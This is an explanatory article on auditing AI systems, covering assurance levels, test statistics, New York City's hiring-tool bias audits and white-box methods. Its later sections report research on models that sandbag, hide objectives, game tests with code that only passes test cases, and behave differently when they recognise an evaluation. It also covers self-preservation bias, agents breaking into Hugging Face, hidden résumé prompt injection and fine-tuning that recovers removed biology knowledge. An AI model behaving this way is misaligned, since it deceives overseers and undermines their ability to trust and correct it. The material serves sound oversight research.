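| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
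| Readiness | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean a good result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would consider AAL-1 too modest to call an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them.

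The vendor's five claims need different levels. An AAL-1 auditor has enough access to refute the claims about the error gap and refusals. Supporting the release policy claim takes the decision records and interviews that come with AAL-2. The training data claim needs AAL-3, because an AAL-2 auditor sees only part of the data. A buyer who cares about one claim should check what access that claim needs before paying for a higher level overall.

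No audit published by early December 2026 appears to state its own level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits, but they applied the label afterwards, as the review came out in October 2025, about three months before the levels did. METR used redacted and unredacted drafts of the report to examine Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR lists four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026 and gives no level for any of them. For the March review, METR (2026) combined non-public evidence from Anthropic with public evidence, including METR's earlier measurements of how long a task Claude can complete.

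A broader METR exercise comes closer to AAL-2. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, along with information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The exercise covered company practices as well as models, but AAL-2 also requires months of work and interviews across several departments.

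The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits, has run a pilot too. Brundage describes its role in *The Launch of AVERI* as trying out audits rather than becoming a regular auditor. In August 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models on a confidential set of safety prompts. It gave Google a private report and published no score. MINT Research's detailed account of the pilot doesn't mention an assurance level, but a test of one model on one set of prompts would fall well short of AAL-2.

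### Errors of scope

An auditor can be right about everything examined and still mislead readers about the company, for example by examining only its best-controlled system. A developer with a popular chatbot also has unfinished models, special versions for large customers and internal tools that can do more than the public product. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor finds the chatbot well controlled and readers assume the same of the rest. Readers can make a similar mistake about security. The chatbot may have excellent protection against misuse while the computers that store its weights are poorly defended, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the chatbot's safeguards.

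A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Suppose an employer uses one AI tool to screen résumés and another to score interviews, and each passes older applicants at 85 per cent of the rate for younger ones. Each tool meets the four-fifths rule. But applicants must pass both, so the combined rate for older applicants is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent of the rate for younger ones, which is below the rule's 80 per cent threshold. Likewise, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still carry it out in small steps when software runs the model on a long task. Conversely, a product built on a worrying model may be safe if the controls around the model are strong.

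An audit's scope may exclude the period when a problem arose. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers investigating for METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI found in its own analysis that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine whole training runs because bad behaviour may appear partway through and disappear before the final version. Such an audit would cover intermediate versions of the model, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

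For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the company as the main unit, looking at its models and products, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This makes sense for a regulator worried about catastrophes. An employer who wants to know about age bias needs an audit of the whole hiring process, but not an inventory of the vendor's chips. In either case, the report should name what the auditor left out, because Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

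Researchers have done little to develop audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviewed 4,259 documents, looking for audits that covered connections between a system's components, between the system and its users, or between several AI systems. Only 58 documents qualified, and 38 of those (65.5 per cent) proposed or outlined an approach rather than applying an existing one. At most two (fewer than 5 per cent) cited an established standard or certification, and most of the audits had no independent external auditor.

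Many of the 58 documents also focused mainly on the model. Technical performance was the most common concern, while only six checked whether connected parts were compatible and only four checked who had authority over decisions. One study claimed to audit systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models. In aviation, by contrast, a fault that involves the whole aircraft requires evidence from a test of the whole aircraft. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024 and excluded the texts of technical standards, so their figures describe research better than the commercial audits of 2026. Even so, a buyer who commissions an audit of several connected AI tools should ask the auditor to explain the method, because there is no established one.

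### Auditing before the standards are ready

Sceptics can reasonably object that auditors have too few agreed standards to apply. An inspector can say whether a bridge is strong enough because engineers agree on the load it must bear. There is no such agreement on how small the risk of an AI catastrophe must be, or how many hours of expert attack a safeguard should survive. An auditor who calls a safety policy adequate is therefore giving an opinion, and another auditor might disagree. Brundage and colleagues themselves write that auditing needs meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to meet them.

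One reply is that auditors can test claims while the standards mature. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, takes this approach. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Checking companies' claims in the meantime gives lawmakers evidence for better rules.

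The reply works for the vendor's five claims. Whether the training data contain applicants' records is a question of fact, and answering it requires no standard. Auditors can also partly judge adequacy, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows. Without any agreed limit on risk, METR could still judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. It could not settle whether "very low" is low enough, which is for governments and the public to decide.

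The first standards also leave open how much risk to accept. METR helped write two of them (METR, 2025). AEF-1 covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations, and STREAM covers what companies should report about their tests, so far only those for chemical and biological weapons. Both should make audits easier to compare.

Because a company can choose to claim very little, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures rather than only confirm results on tests the company picked. The auditor can also publish a list of the claims the company declined to make. If the vendor will give a figure for its refusals but not for the error gap between older and younger applicants, the employer has good reason to test that gap before buying.

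## Testing a system from outside

An employer can begin testing the hiring tool without the vendor's help by sending it invented résumés and counting which ones advance. If the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant but accepts the same résumé with a later graduation year, the employer has proof that it can fail in this way. If the employer draws the résumés at random from a known pool, the share of failures in the sample also estimates the failure rate for the whole pool. But black-box tests cannot show that the tool never fails, because a résumé can take more forms than anyone could try.

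### How many clean tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its uses. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the auditor sets this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the assistant that refused 300 requests, it gives the earlier limit of 1 in 100. To show with the same 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a product with 10 million uses a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day.

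Public safety tests for language models are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73 per cent chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Even on the largest set, it would get a perfect score about one time in eight. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none can rule out 1 in 1,000. A developer that reports zero failures could also publish the upper bound on the failure rate without running any more tests.

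Readers often can't calculate the bound themselves. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares AI developers' published results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on its complexity. The rule of three requires independent tests, so it can't be applied directly to any of these numbers. A "0%" published without the number of tests may even be a few failures rounded down.

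A plan for 30,000 tests also allows no failures. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses is well within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 tests. The auditor should therefore set in advance the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains. If the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of the first and a 20 per cent risk of the second, the plan needs about 195,000 tests and allows up to 12 failures.

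The tests must also be independent and correctly marked. An auditor who writes 100 requests and rewords each one 300 times has 30,000 tests. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, those tests provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones. If the program that marks the answers misses one failure in five, 30,000 tests with no recorded failures provide only as much evidence as 24,000 correctly marked ones.

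Results from a small test can be used to forecast how a model will behave across many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful output. Most samples contain a few queries that are much riskier than the rest, and the highest risk in the sample rose predictably with the number of queries. The researchers used this pattern to forecast harmful behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast is weaker than a bound because it relies on the pattern continuing, but it can warn a developer that a model that showed no failures in testing will probably fail once millions of people use it.

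### Measuring a gap between two groups

For the gap in acceptance rates between older and younger applicants, the auditor needs an estimate with a known margin of error. With n applicants in each group and acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the 95 per cent margin is

d = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If both rates are near 50 per cent, this becomes n = 1.92 / d². Estimating the gap to within five percentage points takes about 770 applicants per group, and estimating it to within two points takes about 4,800. Halving the margin requires four times as many applicants.

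When acceptance rates are lower, an auditor needs fewer cases for the same margin of error, but the margin must be smaller to be useful. Suppose the tool advances 10 per cent of younger applicants. The four-fifths rule then sets the limit for older applicants at 8 per cent, a gap of only two points. With about 1,600 applicants per group, the margin of error is also two points, so the auditor could barely distinguish a tool at the limit from one that advances both groups at the same rate.

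An outsider who invents the résumés needs far fewer of them if they come in pairs that differ only in graduation year, because differences in skill between applicants then don't affect the comparison. If the tool decides differently on 5 per cent of the pairs, about 480 pairs are enough to estimate the gap to within two percentage points. However, the pairs measure only the effect of graduation year. Real older applicants may also have longer careers, more gaps between jobs and experience with obsolete software, and the tool may score them lower for any of these. Paired tests can prove that the tool responds to age, but a small gap within pairs doesn't rule out a large one between real older and younger applicants.

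### Random tests and determined attackers

All the figures so far describe average behaviour, which is how often a system fails on inputs drawn from some pool. Someone who wants to misuse the system cares about its worst-case behaviour, which is how badly it fails on the input that suits them best. Suppose a strange phrase that appears in one in a billion ordinary requests makes an assistant answer any harmful question. An auditor who runs 30,000 random tests has a 0.003 per cent chance of including it. The average failure rate is tiny, but an attacker who knows the phrase succeeds every time. If the attacker posts it online, other people will use it and the average rate will rise too.

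An attacker can also keep trying. If a request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A test of 30 attempts would catch this weakness only about 3 per cent of the time.

An applicant can attack the hiring tool too, for example by hiding an instruction to it in white text on a white background, where a recruiter wouldn't see it. An auditor who draws résumés at random from last year's applications may never come across such a résumé, particularly if the trick is new.

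Auditors hire people to attack the system. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, which the developer can then fix. But if the attackers fail after, say, 200 hours, auditors can't calculate a failure rate from that effort, and a better attacker or a technique discovered next month may still succeed.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed cars that did not. A language model can also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, even if its developer never instructed it to.

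Models often contain the information they would need to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the classifier picked out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, at the layer where it worked best, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier may have relied partly on formatting, and a model can contain information without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, therefore treats recognising a test and behaving more safely because of it as separate questions.

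Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models, in the role of either an existing system or a newer one with better scores, whether the newer system should replace the existing one. One model reasoned, "Maybe the test is a trick", and decided that the safe answer was to recommend further evaluation. The paper warns that if models hide a bias towards keeping their place when they notice a test, the true bias is larger than the measured one.

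The error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no real consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. The effect is not always large, as Transluce's results showed.

Test recognition is harder to deal with than a small sample because running more tests doesn't solve it. Suppose an auditor runs 30,000 tests and finds no failures, but the model recognised 90 per cent of them and behaved perfectly in those. Only the other 3,000 were informative, so the result supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. An auditor who sees only the final answers can't tell how many tests the model recognised. The best defence from outside is to make tests resemble ordinary use, such as by sending real résumés (with the names changed) through the same web form and at the same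 pace as applicants do. An auditor with grey-box access can also search the model's reasoning text for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, the New York City law on automated hiring tools, has produced the largest public collection of audits based on outcomes. The auditor counts who advanced and who didn't, and needs no access to the model. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the method in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of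 each group that scored above the median.

The auditor normally works from past decisions, which may come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The auditor may leave out of the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The published summary must include the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

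The audits leave out disability as well as age, and they don't measure whether rejected applicants were qualified. Comparing how many applicants score above the median can also miss a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which means the rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the women's selection rate is one ninth of the men's.

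Missing data make the published figures even less reliable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8, and nobody recorded the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/150, if none of them advanced, to 90/150, if all of them did, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

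Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that these applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If these applicants were split between groups in the same way as the rest, the figure would be 28 per cent.

Some of the audits tested hardly anything. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, and random scores favor no group, whatever the real tool does. A more common problem was that audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. An audit of other companies' decisions may be close to irrelevant to an employer with its own settings and cut-off scores.

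Still, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, an unfavourable result for the employer. But few employers posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which it is.

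Employers may also have chosen which audits to post. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for posting nothing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

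The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In June 2025, the head of the enforcing department told the city council that it was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work, was taking an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and three quarters of their calls never reached the department. The low number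 of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had picked the 32 companies from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so even a perfect check would have missed every employer that posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to investigate all of the possible violations or to set up a process for finding offenders without waiting for complaints.

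Enforcement may become stricter now that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Connecticut has chosen a lighter rule. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants about such tools but need not commission a bias audit, although courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

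### When outside testing is the better choice

Much of what went wrong in New York came from letting employers decide whether the law applied to them, which data to use and, in practice, whether to publish. An outsider who tests a product directly doesn't depend on any of these decisions. SiteAdvisor didn't need the consent of the websites it checked, so it could expose sites that would never have agreed to an audit. For a journalist or a rejected applicant, black-box testing may be the only kind available.

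A test from outside is also the easiest kind to repeat. If an auditor publishes 480 pairs of résumés and the tool's decisions on them, the vendor, a rival auditor and a sceptical customer can all run the pairs again. They don't have to trust the first auditor's honesty and skill, as they would if the finding were based on confidential documents. In the Comptroller's review, two teams examined the same 32 companies and reached very different results, which shows the value of a second check.

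An outside tester sees the product as its users do, with its filters, settings and web forms in place. An auditor who has only the model's weights could find the model fair without learning that an employer's cut-off score excludes most older applicants. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users and independent researchers often notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. For a claim about average results in ordinary use, such as the error gap between older and younger applicants, outside testing with enough realistic cases is often better evidence than inspecting the model.

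The tester should record the date, the version if the vendor discloses it, and the settings, because a vendor can update an online tool overnight. Keeping some of the test résumés private also helps, because a vendor that has seen them all could adjust the tool to pass those cases. Repeating the published test would then show an improvement that real applicants might never get.

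## Examining a model's internals

Outside tests can measure how often a system fails, but they can't support a claim that a model never does something or is unable to do it. In 2024, when outside audits of the most capable models relied mainly on queries, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors could examine a model far more thoroughly if they could also compute with its weights, activations and gradients. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated, but their own paper surveyed techniques and did not compare audits with and without access. Researchers have since made that comparison in trials. The argument for fine-tuning has held up well, but the argument for reading activations has held up only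 for some claims.

### What each kind of access adds

Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights, but an auditor can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to calculate how the output would change if the input changed slightly. In the toy hiring model, where score = 0.5 × skills − 0.1 × years since graduation, the gradient for years since graduation is −0.1, so one calculation shows the penalty for age. If the tool displays its scores, an outsider can estimate the same number by changing one input at a time. This is easy with two inputs, but a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the outsider would need about 150,000 queries to estimate what an auditor with the weights can compute in one calculation. The auditor can then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, and repeat this until the system fails.

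Text is harder to attack in this way because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Attack programs use gradients to pick out promising substitutions and then try them, and the resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Casper and colleagues accept that some methods that need only queries, including writing prompts by hand, are competitive against language models. They also point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, by building prompts with an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This supports the value of gradients, but it also means that an auditor can sometimes use gradients from another model.

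An auditor with access to a model's activations can attempt a latent-space attack, which changes the activations while the model is running to try to push it into harmful behaviour. A successful attack doesn't prove that a user could do the same, because there may be no prompt that would produce the altered activations. But a model that withstands such attacks will probably withstand many prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

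An auditor can also read the activations, often with a probe. To build one, the auditor runs the model on examples with known answers, such as honest and dishonest statements, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. Casper and colleagues suggest testing for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by checking whether a probe can recover a user's politics from the activations. If the probe fails, that is only partly reassuring, because a better one might succeed.

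Developers often suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and fine-tuning can reveal it. The auditor trains the model briefly on relevant examples. If the ability comes back quickly, the model probably had it all along.

### Recovering knowledge that a developer removed

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of the fine-tuning argument. The researchers took an open model that correctly answered 70 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and applied eight methods meant to remove that knowledge. The scores fell to between 24 and 32 per cent, about what guessing would give. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

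No model scored above 39 per cent with the best prompt. The best alteration brought seven of the eight models back to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth stayed at 36 per cent, but it could barely write fluent text. One of the seven went from 24 to 38 per cent with the best prompt and to 71 per cent with the best alteration, slightly above its score before the forgetting. An auditor limited to queries would have concluded that this model's developer had removed most of the knowledge, when all of it was still there.

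Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients, so access to gradients alone would not have exposed the problem. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to expose it, and could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps.

Che and colleagues also found that models vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks tended to be vulnerable to prompts too, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate what future prompts might achieve, erring on the high side. But the pattern comes from versions of one fairly small model, and a future prompt could still recover more than fine-tuning does. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

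Fine-tuning may teach a model something new, and some of the attacks on the biology models used biology papers as training text. Sixteen steps is little time to learn a subject, which suggests that the models already had the knowledge. An auditor can check this by giving the same training to a similar model that never had it. If both improve equally, the test is no evidence that the first model already had the knowledge.

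### Detecting models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, met the same difficulty in a contest it staged over sandbagging, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which scored lower on some tests than they could have. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

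The detecting team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a model that was deliberately underperforming on almost every test, and it suspected all three honest models of doing the same. One of those three was a small public model that the other team had padded to look bigger. The detecting team expected better performance from a model of that apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

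Prompting misled the team most. The team expected a model that was holding back to improve sharply under the right prompt, but honest models improved as much or more, sometimes after a prompt unrelated to the task. The probes worked better than the team realised. On test after test, they gave raised deception scores to the model that the team wrongly cleared. But the scores also rose with harmless habits, such as frequent double negatives, and the team gave the probes little weight because it couldn't tell these false alarms from real ones.

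In the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained a model on a single correct answer and measured how much the model improved on the whole test. This exposed the model that the team had wrongly cleared. Checks after the game showed that the method would also have worked on the other model that was holding back, raising its score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it underperformed. During the game, the team had trained that model only on other tests, so it didn't see this improvement and dropped its correct suspicion. The team finished with two of the five right.

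A gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was holding back, because honest models also improved, one of them by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Adding random noise to the weights, which also needs full access, was even less conclusive. The best scores rose by an average of 9 per cent on tasks where a model was holding back and 4 per cent where it wasn't.

If an auditor is checking what a model can do and restores its full performance, they can report the higher score without deciding whether the model had been hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from dangerous-ability tests before relying on the results. An auditor needs to detect hiding only if the claim is about the model's honesty, and no method in the contest detected this reliably.

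Fine-tuning needs correct answers to train on, which are hard to supply for open-ended work such as research. The contest had only one detecting team and ten models, including those in a practice round, too few to estimate how often any method works. The other team had trained the models directly to underperform, and a model that had to reason its way to underperforming might be easier to catch. The methods that showed promise all required more access than queries alone, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside evaluators often don't get that much.

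### Searching for a hidden goal

The Institute's detectors were looking for a known problem. In an earlier game at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that one of the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and that the team limited to queries failed.

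This is evidence for deeper access, but it comes from one model and only one team without that access. The other teams also received the weights and the training data together, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. A replay of the game with AI agents in place of people suggests that both did. The agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate activations into something a person can read. In one investigation, an agent used these tools to identify a possible tendency to recommend bottled water too often, and a check confirmed it. A single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to solving it. Anthropic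 had also used the game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on unfamiliar models.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried the idea on many more models and found internals much less useful. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and also trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which didn't use internals, raised this to 58 per cent. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

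Tools for reading or changing activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. In the easier half of those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. In the models trained most thoroughly against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. This may explain why examining internals worked so well in the Anthropic game, since Sheshadri and colleagues adopted Marks and colleagues' idea of training on documents. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a real model might acquire a hidden goal.

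The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that the tools found. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An interpretability tool picked up activity related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger investigator might have done better, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards. The best tool in the study also needs control over the raw text that the model continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. An auditor should ask for that control even if the developer refuses to share activations.

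Results also vary with the type of bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. Three tools that use the models' internals all helped the agent find racial bias. But one of them, which steers the model by altering its activations, made the agent less successful at finding age bias than it was with queries alone.

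### Trading access against data and computing power

These experiments all test whether access to a model's internals helps, but an auditor negotiating with a developer also needs to know what could replace that access. Goyal and colleagues studied this by jointly varying access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power, which they measured by the size of the auditor's probe.

The method begins with an audit task for which the researcher already knows the right answers. The researcher trains a probe with a little of each resource, scores it on new cases, and repeats this for every combination of amounts of the three resources. The researcher then draws lines through combinations with the same score, like contours on a map. If a line connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other. If more access alone doesn't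 change the score, it isn't worth demanding. The exercise requires full access from the start, so an auditor can't run it on the system under audit, but regulators could use the results to decide what access auditors should get.

**Measuring a fairness gap.** The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries and responses for each estimate. They scored the probe by its mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of its mistakes, ignoring whether each one is too high or too low:

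MAE = (|estimate₁ − truth₁| + … + |estimateₘ − truthₘ|) / m

If two classifiers have true gaps of 0.10 and 0.30, and the probe estimates 0.15 and 0.27, the absolute errors are 0.05 and 0.03 and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.04.

With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the MAE by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from internals makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, which the auditor already sees. An employer who wants to know whether the hiring tool treats older applicants differently should spend the money on more test cases.

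**Detecting swapped responses.** A dishonest vendor could answer an auditor's query about an older applicant with the tool's decision on a similar younger one. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found a similar input that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence, and substituted the response to that input. They then used a probe to try to identify which responses were genuine.

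The score for this task is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

When the auditor saw only the final decisions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. "Advance" is a plausible answer to almost any résumé, so it doesn't show which résumé produced it. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average. The classifiers processed their input in stages called layers. Access to the activations of the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details that later layers discard. With all these gains, the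 average was still only about 0.69, though it includes probes with very little data.

The simulated vendor swapped the input but passed on the resulting activations unaltered. A real dishonest vendor might forge the activations too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that faking several consistent layers would be harder than faking one answer. An outsider can also send the same résumé through an ordinary customer's account and compare the decisions, a check the experiment left out.

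**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The researchers took existing transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the model had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

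Here, access to one of the model's hidden layers improved a probe more than a large increase in training data did. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one layer reached an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.90 for a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. On average, the layer nearest the output added 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it was trained on all the transcripts.

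Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. Mistral's model was also the only one where access to deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule that sets auditors' access based on one model could therefore give them too little for another.

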